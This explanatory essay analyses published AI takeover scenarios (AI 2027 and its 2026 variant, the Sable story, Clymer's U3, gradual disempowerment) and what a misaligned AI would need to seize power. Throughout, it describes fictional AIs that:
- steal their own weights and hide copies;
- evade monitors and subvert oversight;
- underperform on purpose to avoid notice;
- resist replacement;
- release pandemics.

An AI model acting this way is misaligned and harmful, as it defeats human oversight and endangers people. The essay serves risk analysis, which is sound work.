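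It is also unclear whether an aligned or a misaligned AI does better when both exist. An aligned AI doesn't have to maintain a false story, and people will support it once they work out which AI to trust. In this scenario, that support includes most of the world's AI chips. A misaligned AI can exploit any field in which attacking is easier than defending, and it doesn't have to ask permission. Elara-3, for example, would not have armed criminals to win over the police, or would at least have asked Elaris first. Steven thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have taken over with more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

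Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found its months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's war games. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. Steven is more optimistic about alignment than most of the team, which he says is partly why Elaris succeeds.

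### Who enforces the deal?

Each side would like to break the agreement if it could do so safely. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two, or, less likely, they might build a decisive weapon first. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such shifts in power make bargains between humans and AIs especially hard to keep, because both sides can expect the stronger party to demand new terms later.

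The three AIs respond by designing a fourth, Consensus-1, that is more powerful than any of them. Governments know that it will enforce an arms control treaty, but only the White House knows that it will also enforce the division of space. Consensus-1 will run on new chips that cannot run anything else. The new chips don't have to replace every old one, because once Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of all chips, a country that wanted to attack another would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

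The deal is most fragile during the nearly one year it takes to make the new chips. Governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, so that nobody can use them to train new models. This makes the American promise more believable, because Elara-3 can't keep pulling ahead. Goldstein recommends capping AI capabilities for much the same reason. But intelligence agencies still have to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total, and the United States has to watch people closely enough to detect whether anyone is making more viruses.

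Steven thinks the deal could plausibly collapse during this period. If it did, the two AIs would attempt their takeover and a world war would follow. Steven wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out.

The AI Futures Project has since written about a deal it would recommend. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in places it could audit. People would have agreed to the terms before any AI could threaten them.

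One reader of the 2026 story also doubted the bargain, pointing out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to reveal their secret weapons to prove that they were dangerous. Steven replied on the AI Futures Project blog that the AIs would attack immediately if Elara-3 refused the deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it had learned. The same reader wondered why other countries would sign a treaty with such suspicious terms. Steven thought they would see no alternative except war or American domination, and that several superhumanly persuasive AIs would be urging them to sign.

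Once Consensus-1 is running, everyone depends on its having the right goals. Its designers are fairly sure, but not certain, that it does, and humans can't check. In AI 2027's race ending, two misaligned AIs design a system with the same name and purpose, and it kills almost everyone. The 2026 version turns out better because Elara-3 is one of the designers. Elara-3 would have to notice any trap the other two built in, and only weeks earlier Agent-4 had cast doubt on its findings when they tested each other.

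The agreement also has to be made while humans can still do the AIs serious damage. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple model of bargaining to show why. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose an AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. Let *x* be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI, and let *γ* be the damage they could do if talks failed, as a fraction of everything the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before only if

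*x* < *γ*

If humans need 5% of the resources, for example, they must be able to destroy more than 5% of what the AI could achieve. In December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, so *γ* is large. Mohseni assumes that *γ* shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the same damage matters less to an AI that can produce much more. The model has a single AI population, while in the story one of the three AIs is on the humans' side. Even so, if Consensus-1 failed decades later, people might not get such good terms again.

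The governments that adopted Agent-4 have no say in the division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell them only about the arms control treaty. The promise that they could shut the AI down gives them little protection by the end of 2028, when most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1. Agent-4 had also offered to protect countries from a world government led by the United States, but in the following decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and countries join such a world government.

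## Scenarios that contain only one of the two stages

The bargain in the 2026 variant is possible because governments have handed some of their power to AIs and kept the rest. Other writers describe catastrophes in which one of the two stages is almost missing. In two stories from 2025, an AI defeats humanity although people have handed it little more than research and ordinary office work. In an academic paper from the same year, people hand over nearly everything and no AI has to seize power.

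### Sable, an AI that starts with very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the first story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fictional company Galvanic has just trained Sable, an AI that remembers what it learns, thinks better the more computers it runs on, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI) for 16 hours to work on hard math problems.

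Sable has time for more than a trillion steps of thought. If each step were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much, according to a book passage in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable spends much of the night learning and improving its ways of thinking. After an hour, its thoughts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise thoughts about escaping. It solves a few of the problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved because a proof would attract attention.

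Galvanic then sells Sable to large companies, which run copies on their networks. People delegate nothing more to Sable before it starts acting against them, so Sable has to get everything else in secret. It steals its own weights and finds 2,000 GPUs to run them on, 1% of the number Galvanic lent it for the night. It also acquires money, human helpers, some robots in a remote barn and access to biology laboratories. When Galvanic prepares a smaller model for the public, Sable secretly substitutes one of its own design.

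Sable can't simply make itself smarter, because it has the same alignment problem as its makers. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand.

After several months, Sable's main worry is that someone else will build a rival AI. It sabotages other companies but cannot reach some military laboratories. It wants to weaken humans without losing the people who keep its computers running, so it causes a pandemic that people can treat only with the help of its public model, which lets Sable choose whom to save. People devote every GPU in the world to running the model. Within six months, a tenth of the population has died, and so many workers are missing that nobody resists automation any longer. Factories begin producing humanoid robots to replace the dead.

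Most of the delegation in this story therefore comes after the first attack. People build a robot economy because of the pandemic, whereas in AI 2027 they build one because they fear China. Sable ends up with similar help, but unlike Agent-5, it first has to risk attacking people who could still switch it off.

Surviving workers and the new robots run the infrastructure until Sable understands its own mind, three years after it left Galvanic. It then redesigns itself, becomes superintelligent and develops technology that needs neither humans nor the old robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it didn't, they would die as it used up the planet.

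### How much depends on the details?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may seem plausible, but a story with many such choices is very unlikely to come true as written. They do predict the story's ending if companies and countries keep racing to build superintelligence. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where a person can easily foresee who will win without being able to foresee the program's moves.

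*Why did you pick this setup?* invites unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. It reports that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

The chess comparison leaves out starting resources. Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and even a very strong program can lose to an ordinary player if it starts with too few. Sable begins with no property, no legal standing and no army. Yudkowsky and Soares often give Sable several ways to get past an obstacle, so the story depends less on any one of them. But the alternatives help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and Galvanic could have stopped most of them by understanding what Sable was thinking on the first night.

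The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. The story is more useful for working out what an AI would need to take over if it started with almost nothing.

Some of Sable's unusual abilities may not be necessary. AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story in which Sable is more like existing language models. It runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind and reasons in text, as those models do. AI in Context concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But this version of Sable would find it harder to keep secrets, because people have a better chance of understanding an AI that reasons in text.

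### U3, an AI with a research laboratory

U3, the AI in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), starts with more power than Sable because it takes over research and development at the company that built it, much as Agent-4 does at OpenBrain. People worry about its goals and can't follow its reasoning, but commercial and international competition keeps the work going. U3 pretends to cooperate until it is superintelligent, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

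After that, the story is closer to Sable's. U3 gains secret control of its makers' computers, undermines their safety measures and prepares for a time when it can no longer rely on human society.

| | Sable | U3 |
|---|---|---|
| What people gave it | 200,000 GPUs for one night, then work on companies' networks | Research and development at its company |
| What it had to obtain secretly | Its own weights, 2,000 GPUs, money, helpers, some robots and access to laboratories | Control of its makers' computers, copies of itself around the world and hidden industrial bases |
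| How it weakens humans | A pandemic that people need its help to treat | A war between major powers, then biological weapons |
| How it keeps its hardware running | Surviving workers, then robots that replace the dead | The hidden bases, with help from human collaborators |

The hidden bases are probably the hardest part of Clymer's story to believe. Fods12's objections about slow construction apply much more strongly to U3 than to Cotra's Alex, which builds openly for Magma. An industrial base needs land, electricity, deliveries and workers, and U3 has to explain all of them to anyone who asks. In AI 2027, by contrast, the robot factories operate in public view.

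U3 needs less industry than the AIs in AI 2027 because it destroys so much of what humans have. It only has to outgrow the remnants of human governments, whereas Consensus-1 builds enough to overpower two intact superpowers. This makes the timing more dangerous for U3, because attacking before its bases can maintain themselves may destroy suppliers it still depends on, while waiting risks someone finding the bases.

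U3 eventually confines the few survivors to places it manages. Neither Clymer's story nor Sable's requires generals to put AI in charge of their weapons first, so keeping AI out of the armed forces would not prevent either takeover. Preventing them would depend more on securing the AI companies' computers and noticing what their systems were doing.

### Gradual disempowerment: no coup required

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with only the first stage. AI improves step by step and replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Humans gradually lose influence over all three and can't get it back.

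The argument is that these institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would not last long. Once AI can do the work, this pressure to look after people weakens, even if every law stays the same.

A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has less to spend if it neglects schools and hospitals, because people then earn less. If it orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, they may refuse. In a scenario where AI systems later do nearly all the work, the government taxes data centres instead, and automated police carry out its orders. Elections continue, but people can no longer put pressure on the government by going on strike or refusing to serve. Spending on a new data centre brings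 in more tax than spending on a school, so a minister who still favours schools has a smaller budget the following year.

Nobody in this example has to want people to lose power. The government wants revenue, a company wants lower costs, and a voter may prefer an AI's advice to a politician's. Anyone who limits their use of AI risks being outcompeted by someone who doesn't. AI systems then draft the laws, advise politicians on which ones to pass, and interpret them. Each system may do its own job as its developer intended, so Kulveit and colleagues don't think that aligning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent this outcome.

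The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that make money from AI can fund political campaigns for more automation. AI-written books, films and news can make the handover seem normal, and governments can then relax the rules that slowed it down. People need food, land and energy, but other uses of these resources may become more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think disempowerment could end in human extinction, even if no AI decides to kill anyone.

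This scenario resembles Part I of Christiano's story, but Christiano puts more weight on AI systems that pursue the wrong measurable targets. The scenario also needs a stricter test than whether people have become less important. Sienicki and Sienicki count surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A world could meet both conditions even if its people were numerous and rich and still had the formal right to overrule their machines.

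### Wouldn't the owners stay in charge?

Tom Davidson raised the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that people may lose their wages, but the owners of companies and data centres will receive the income from those assets. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among them could push those wages close to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the rest. Owners could also have AIs invest on their behalf. A small group of humans would hold power in such an economy, though most people might lose it.

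Davidson also wondered how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and they have strong selfish reasons to stay in charge. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He added that people have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it.

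Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces the owner's rights. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the 13th century, the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has practically no say in them. He expected a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, and thought the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than directs it.

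Kulveit had already answered similar objections in February 2025, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Critics answer worries about the economy by saying that the state can regulate it, worries about the state by saying that culture will keep it in check, and worries about culture by saying that people's economic power will protect it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems come to depend less on people at the same time, so each has to do more to protect the others just as it is weakening.

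Davidson thought the mutual support among these three systems might equally well keep people in charge, since people control all of them at the start. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why people could still lose control, but they do not establish how strong the pressure in that direction would be. In August 2025, Wiblin put the question about ownership to David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea, but he still put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%.

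The economic part of the dispute comes down to whether people's property grows as fast as everything else. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and the property of human owners by 20%. After 20 years, the owners are about 38 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to

(1.20 ÷ 1.30)²⁰ ≈ 0.20

or a fifth of what it was. Davidson would expect AI advisers to close the gap between the two growth rates. Kulveit thought it would be hard to spread investments across an economy that was changing so radically. Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But the same restrictions would presumably apply to AIs, so they would mainly benefit the humans who were allowed to invest. That again leads to a few very powerful people.

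One of the paper's authors suggested why even those few might give up power. A leader might accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI do as it pleased with their domain. If enough leaders accepted such deals, the others would have to do the same or fall behind. This answers Davidson better than the example of the king does, because it explains why someone who understood the danger would still give up power.

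In his original post, Davidson had also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with AIs that don't want to take over but divert resources to their own projects. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, come to believe it is harmless, and prefer AIs that don't mention the problem. Eventually the AIs keep more than 99% of what they produce. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change was unlikely.

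The AIs in this version have to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time, without their alignment getting much better or worse. Davidson doubted that this could last, because millions of AIs would have years to do alignment research. If they did the research honestly, alignment would probably improve. If they sabotaged it to keep their influence, they would be seeking power, and the scenario would begin to look like AI 2027.

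### What if people resist?

A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out another weakness in the example of the king, which is that English kings lost some of their power through violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and opponents overthrew James II. The French then executed Louis XVI, and British kings gave up much of their remaining power peacefully after seeing what could happen if they refused. In the commenter's view, the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by bloodless surrender in the rest.

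Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios more broadly for containing plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that slows it down, and for showing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements for and against AI, and adopt it at different speeds in different countries. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

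History gives reason to expect resistance, but much of the evidence comes from societies that needed the people who were resisting. Strikers could close a factory because it couldn't run without them. They will have less power over a factory that can run without them, so opposition is more likely to succeed early, while machines still need human workers. If people try to take power back later, the AI systems and whoever benefits from them must either give way or refuse. If the AI systems refuse, that is a seizure, and the scenario has both stages. It is similarly unclear whether Christiano's version without a visible catastrophe has one stage or both.

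### What each group has to assume

Sable and U3 have to do in secret much of what Agent-5 does with permission. Suppose an AI must carry out 100 hidden operations and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Its chance of completing all of them unnoticed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the AI is skilled enough to reduce the risk to 0.1% each time, its chance rises to about 90%, so a more capable AI can rely less on luck. But it must also be able to make up for not being given money, computers and factories. If it is caught early, humans still control their governments, armies and power stations.

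The AI systems in gradual disempowerment don't need to hide anything or defeat anyone. They only need to be good and cheap enough for people to keep using them. Humans have to go on handing over power for years or decades, including after some of them have begun to suffer from it. If they had a 5% chance each year of taking back enough power to stop the process, the chance that they would fail for 50 years in a row would be

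0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If people had a 1% chance each year of taking power back, the chance that they would not do so within 50 years would be about 61%. The result depends heavily on how quickly people lose the skills, money and political influence they would need to recover. Recovery must also remain out of reach after the 50 years. In a scenario with both stages, people need to keep delegating only until an AI is strong enough to stop them from taking the power back.

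## What delegation contributes to the seizure

An AI that already runs factories and advises ministers could take over with less ability than one that starts in a sealed laboratory. People may have handed it weapons, information or authority that it would otherwise have to get for itself. A capable enough AI could steal or build most of these things, so how much delegation helps a takeover depends partly on how capable the AI is.

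### Competitive pressure in place of ability

Clarke and Martin described this trade-off in their second post, which examined what each of their seven scenarios has to assume. In the fastest scenarios, one AI must be able to defeat everybody starting from almost nothing, but it acts so soon after its release that people's eagerness to use it hardly matters. In the slow scenarios, the AIs can be weaker because they already control factories, money and perhaps drones when they act. However, people have to keep installing misaligned systems for years, even after some have done visible harm, so these scenarios assume stronger competitive pressure.

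Delegation also changes the abilities an AI needs to seize power. An AI that controls nothing needs persuasion and hacking to get hold of other people's equipment, while an AI that already operates the equipment may only have to use it well. Clarke and Martin thought the AIs in Part II of *What failure looks like* needed less ability than those in most of the other stories, because a war or disaster has already weakened people. But the incentives to deploy AI have to be very strong in that scenario, since people must keep deploying it despite early failures that may include machines seizing property or resisting being switched off.

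Clarke and Martin considered two precedents for whether people would carry on after such failures. Governments with nuclear weapons have not used them in every war where doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. By contrast, the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and governments were discussing climate change at the highest level by the late 1960s, but emissions kept rising. They thought the better comparison would depend on how soon the harm follows the profit and whether it falls on the people who profited. An AI that earns money for years while hiding its goals seems much closer to climate change.

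The size of the advantage a takeover requires is also hard to estimate. Anyone fighting the whole world would seem to need a substantial share of its output, weapons or computing power. Clarke and Martin pointed out that history suggests less can be enough: Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 but controlled a significant fraction of the world's resources 20 years later. But President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in 1933, giving him control of an industrial economy and an army that other people had built. The example is therefore good evidence that someone of human ability can do enormous damage with delegated power, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could do without it.

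### Six possible contributions

The table shows where the AI gets each of six advantages. "From people" means that humans knowingly hand over the advantage, and "in secret" means that the AI gets it without their consent. The table leaves out gradual disempowerment because that scenario doesn't involve a seizure.

| Scenario | Physical means | Robot economy | Loss of human skill or ability to switch AI off | Trust and inside information | Design of successors | Rival AIs |
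|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | In secret | None beforehand | Little | From people, after good behaviour in tests | It improves itself | It outpaces them |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | From people: armies, police, infrastructure | Not specified | Yes, and this is decisive | From people: it gives advice | Not specified | Automated safeguards fail or change sides |
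| Cotra | Partly from people: orders, remote machinery | Not specified | Staff can't follow its work | From people: it writes the data centre's software | From people: it does the AI research | Mostly copies of itself |
| AI 2027, race ending | From people: weapons and factories | From people, before the killing | Yes, from about the end of 2027 | From people: it advises the government | From people | It makes a pact with the Chinese AI |
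| AI Futures Project, 2026 variant | Drones and missiles from people; backdoors and viruses in secret | None | Little | From China and over a dozen other governments | It shares the design with an aligned AI | An aligned rival is overtaking it |
| Sable | In secret: money, laboratories, a few robots | From people, after the pandemic | Many workers die in the pandemic | From companies, then from patients | In secret: it replaces a public model | It sabotages most of them |

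**Physical means.** An AI can't seize power violently without some way to affect the physical world, and delegation makes that access routine. The data centre in Cotra's story sends out payments, robot designs, and orders for chemicals and synthetic DNA every day, and one dangerous order among thousands might go unnoticed. An AI with enough skill could also get physical access without delegation, by hacking equipment, renting it or persuading someone to use it.

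Delegating control of some weapons greatly reduces the skill an AI needs. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. In AI 2027, by contrast, biological weapons kill most people, and the AI needs drones only for the few survivors, such as people in bunkers or on submarines. The enormous military build-up matters mainly because it leaves nobody able to fight back.

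**Trust and inside information.** Within a few months of its introduction to Washington, Agent-5 in *AI 2027* knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government. It can tell one official what a senator wants and suggest a trade. It also knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop it, and makes sure none appears. This is easier because Agent-5 designed much of the system that monitors it.

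Trust is harder to replace than information. An AI could get the same information by reading stolen emails, but theft wouldn't make a minister follow its advice. Every AI in the table is trusted to some degree, even Bostrom's, which researchers let out of its test environment because it behaved well. Trust isn't strictly necessary, though, because an AI might escape and rely on force or on people who don't know they are dealing with an AI.

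**Loss of skill and the ability to switch AI off.** In June 2027 of the same story, OpenBrain's research would slow by half if all its human researchers left. By September the researchers can barely follow the work, so they could not continue it without the AI. In August, officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. That protects people only while they can recognise such activity, and Agent-5 later subverts the monitoring.

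People's dependence on AI helps the AI seize power in most scenarios, but a more capable AI can do without it. Only Christiano's story depends on people losing the ability to cope without AI. In the other scenarios, a misaligned AI can make itself hard to switch off by other means, such as by hiding copies around the world, as Agent-4 does in the 2026 variant.

**Control over successors.** A misaligned AI may lose its chance of achieving its goals if its developers replace it with a system that has different ones. If they ask it to design the replacement, it can try to pass its own goals on. To do this, it first has to work out how to give another AI particular goals, a problem its developers haven't solved either. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 also holds back research that would lead to its replacement by an AI it didn't control.

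An AI that could win before it was replaced would not need this control, and one that escaped might avoid replacement. But an escaped AI has to find computing power to train a successor, while Agent-4 can use OpenBrain's. Delegation is most useful here to an AI that expects to be obsolete within months.

**Removal or co-option of rivals.** A strong AI that was loyal to humans could expose a planned seizure or help defeat it. The race ending of AI 2027 has no such AI. Agent-5's only serious rival, DeepCent's AI, is also misaligned and sides with Agent-5 against humans. Both governments then agree to replace the two AIs with Consensus-1, which has no rival. If a country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

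Misaligned AIs can also combine without anyone's permission. In the AI Futures Project's variant, Deep-1 and Agent-4 mix hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation so that neither can easily betray the other. Sotala imagines a simpler case in which Google follows the advice of a strategy AI whose obscure code secretly sabotages other AI projects. An AI with a large enough lead could ignore its rivals, but otherwise it has to deal with any strong rival that would help humans. Delegation may help it do this, or may create the rival.

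### Staying alive after the strike

An AI would find it much easier to kill people than to manage without them. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, considers Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth suddenly falls over dead. If that happened in a society like today's, nobody would be left to run the power stations, so the AI would probably doom itself as well.

To avoid this, the AI would need a robot economy that could keep growing after every human had died. In their 2026 debate, Cotra thought such an economy was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

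Lee's doubts were partly about maintenance. A robot may do a task well and still be useless if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. Suppose every robot breaks down after seven days of work. If another robot needs one day to repair it, including making the parts, a seventh of all robot labour goes on repairs. If the repair takes seven days, the robots can do nothing else.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee argued that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies had good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

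Delegation probably helps the AI most by preparing it to run chip plants without people. An AI that has worked in the plants for years can learn from the staff and find out what it doesn't know while they are still there to correct its mistakes. If it kills them before it has learned enough, an unexpected fault may stop production for good. Greater intelligence could shorten the search for a solution, but the AI would still have to experiment on machines it might not be able to replace.

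The AI would not need a working chip plant on the day of the strike, however. Suppose it has ten million chips, needs one million to go on operating, and loses 10% of the remainder each year. After *t* years it has

10 million × 0.9ᵗ

chips, which falls to one million after about 22 years. It could use that time to rebuild the industry, provided it could also maintain its power supply and cooling. With nobody else using electricity, its fuel would last longer. But 22 years is not very generous if Lee is right that it might take decades even with the rest of humanity available to help. An AI that already had millions of robots would have a much better chance than one with a few in a barn.

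The AI might instead keep some people alive. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI made all the important decisions and told workers what to do through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggested that a few thousand workers might be enough if robots did the rest. Lee expected far more, perhaps tens of millions, because many of the jobs are in scattered places. For example, if a mine in Chile occasionally needs a human to fix something, someone has to live nearby.

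An AI in this position could control the world, but it would need human labour, so exterminating humanity would be self-defeating. People might still be able to bargain with it or sabotage it if they could organise well enough to stop work in many places at once.

Cotra also described how superintelligent AI might avoid needing ordinary robots, by directing laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Sable, too, eventually develops technology that makes its robots unnecessary. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* proposes a less exotic sequence, in which an AI takes over one country, builds robots there and then releases biological weapons. The AI still has a robot economy before the killing starts, but it gets that economy by seizing a country.

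An AI therefore needs a robot economy, or some technology that does the same work, to kill everyone and survive, but not to take control. Reasons to doubt that an AI could cause extinction are thus not necessarily reasons to doubt that it could take control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argued that wiping out humanity would not be easy. RAND had examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable, it concluded that an AI would need four things in any of these cases: the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

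The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI would not need to hurry once humans had lost control, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan. This reply is strongest if people have no realistic chance of recovering control. If the AI still depends on their work, they may have many years to try to recover it.

### Catastrophe without complete victory

An AI doesn't have to survive or win to cause a disaster. In 2018 Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk of ten million or more deaths. This is a much lower threshold than a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that killed a billion people and then broke down for lack of electricity would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

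Sotala argues that such an AI need not be generally superintelligent. Skill in one crucial area, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, might be enough. How much skill the AI would need depends on the defences it faced. Better protection against pandemics, for example, would raise the level of skill a terrorist or an AI needed to attack with a virus. Clarke and Martin imagined a related case in which an AI hardly more capable than its rivals takes over because it has found one weakness that nobody else has noticed.

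Delegation can get an AI to the lower threshold long before it could win. In the 2026 variant, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have only a 10% chance of taking over, but their drones, missiles and viruses could kill enormous numbers of people. Keeping weapons away from AI would therefore be worthwhile even if Lee were right that AI will depend on humans for another 50 years.

AIs that do not aim to rule the world may also be dangerous. Sotala considers an AI that seeks only enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs. Another of Sotala's scenarios is a series of "wars of the desperate AIs", in which weak systems rebel because each expects a stronger one to win if it waits. Humans eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. The turmoil could make it harder for governments to cooperate, and a later AI might then do even more harm.

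### Three roles of the final act

The stories also differ in what the final act accomplishes, which becomes clearer if one imagines that it fails.

In Cotra's story, the seizure transfers control. Until then, humans decide Alex's scores and can retrain or delete its copies. If the seizure failed, Magma could still shut Alex down, though Cotra expected Magma to be reluctant.

In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the sudden breakdown comes once people can no longer recover from it. A few years earlier, the same failures might have caused a bad week before engineers replaced the faulty systems. If people somehow stopped one breakdown but remained as dependent on AI, they would be just as vulnerable in the next crisis. Christiano expected many humans to sympathise with the AI systems in any conflict, which would make recovery harder. He also thought that if progress were fast enough, the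 basic problem could arise inside one laboratory, before AI had spread through society.

In AI 2027, humans have already lost control by the time the AI kills them. If the biological weapons had failed in 2030, the survivors would still have faced the AI's robot armies and a government that followed its advice, so they would not have regained control.

Sable's pandemic comes at an earlier stage than any of these acts, and people respond to it by giving Sable more computers and robots. An attack can therefore lead people to delegate more power to an AI, as well as depend on power they have already delegated.

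The role of the seizure also determines which safeguards could help. Guards and a separate power switch at the data centre might defeat Alex's coup. In Christiano's story, people would need spare equipment and staff who had practised working without AI. Neither set of safeguards would be much use by 2030 in the race ending, because any effective safeguard would have had to work before the robots were built.

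### What the AI gives up by waiting for delegation

An AI needs time to accumulate delegated power. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but Consensus-1 kills people only in mid-2030. In the meantime, people could change their minds, make progress on alignment or replace the AI with something better. Waiting longer helps the AI only if the power it gains outweighs these risks.

The AI also has to keep earning human approval. Agent-4 in AI 2027 does most of its assigned work as instructed, partly because the developers would notice if it became less useful and retrain it. In mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, although officials almost always agree. Regulators still have to approve its new medicines. An AI in this position spends much of its time on other people's goals, and some of that work may strengthen human defences against it.

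Wider use also brings more scrutiny. Customers run an AI in conditions its developers never tested, and any of them may discover that it lies or cuts corners. Clarke and Martin argued that the result depends on how well people can correct such behaviour with small fixes. There is no takeover if the fixes always work, and if they never work, failures pile up and people may stop using the systems. The dangerous case is when each fix solves the immediate problem and people become confident enough to delegate more, until the systems are too capable to be corrected this way.

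In that case, scrutiny may do little to show whether a model is safe because, as Cotra noted, an unsafe model that has learned to recognise the tests can pass them too.

Finally, delegation gives rivals time to grow. In the AI Futures Project's variant, the US government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris while other governments are adopting Agent-4. Over 300,000 automated researchers at Elaris improve Elara-3, and the company devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control. Agent-4 also gains power, but more slowly.

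## Why an AI already in charge would still strike, and when

By early 2030 in the race ending of AI 2027, people agree to almost everything the AI Consensus-1 asks for, and it kills them anyway. An AI in that position seems to have little left to gain from violence. Whether it would still strike depends on what it lacks, how safe its position is and what it could get by waiting.

### What is left to take

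*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI should expect people to take back the power they have lent it. Suppose an AI's goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it. A replacement with an overlap of 80% would be worth much more to the company, so the company will want to switch. The law lets the company delete the old AI like any other software, and the government would probably help if the AI resisted. The company would get the benefit of the switch, while most of the harm from any retaliation would fall on other people, so it may take risks that the public would not.

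A misaligned AI that runs the factories this year may expect a different system to run them next year. It would have reason to object even if it didn't value its own survival, because its successor would use the factories for other purposes.

The AI's power is also incomplete. As long as people make some decisions, they will sometimes decide against what the AI wants, such as by refusing it more electricity. An AI that wants reward, like Cotra's Alex, still lacks control over its own scores.

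People also own things the AI could use, including land, energy and chips. Salib and Goldstein point out that each side sees the other's projects as a waste of these resources. For example, a company and a misaligned AI would each want the company's chips used for its own goals.

Finally, people who have built one very capable AI can build another. A small group with enough chips might do this even after losing control of every army, and the new system might be loyal to them.

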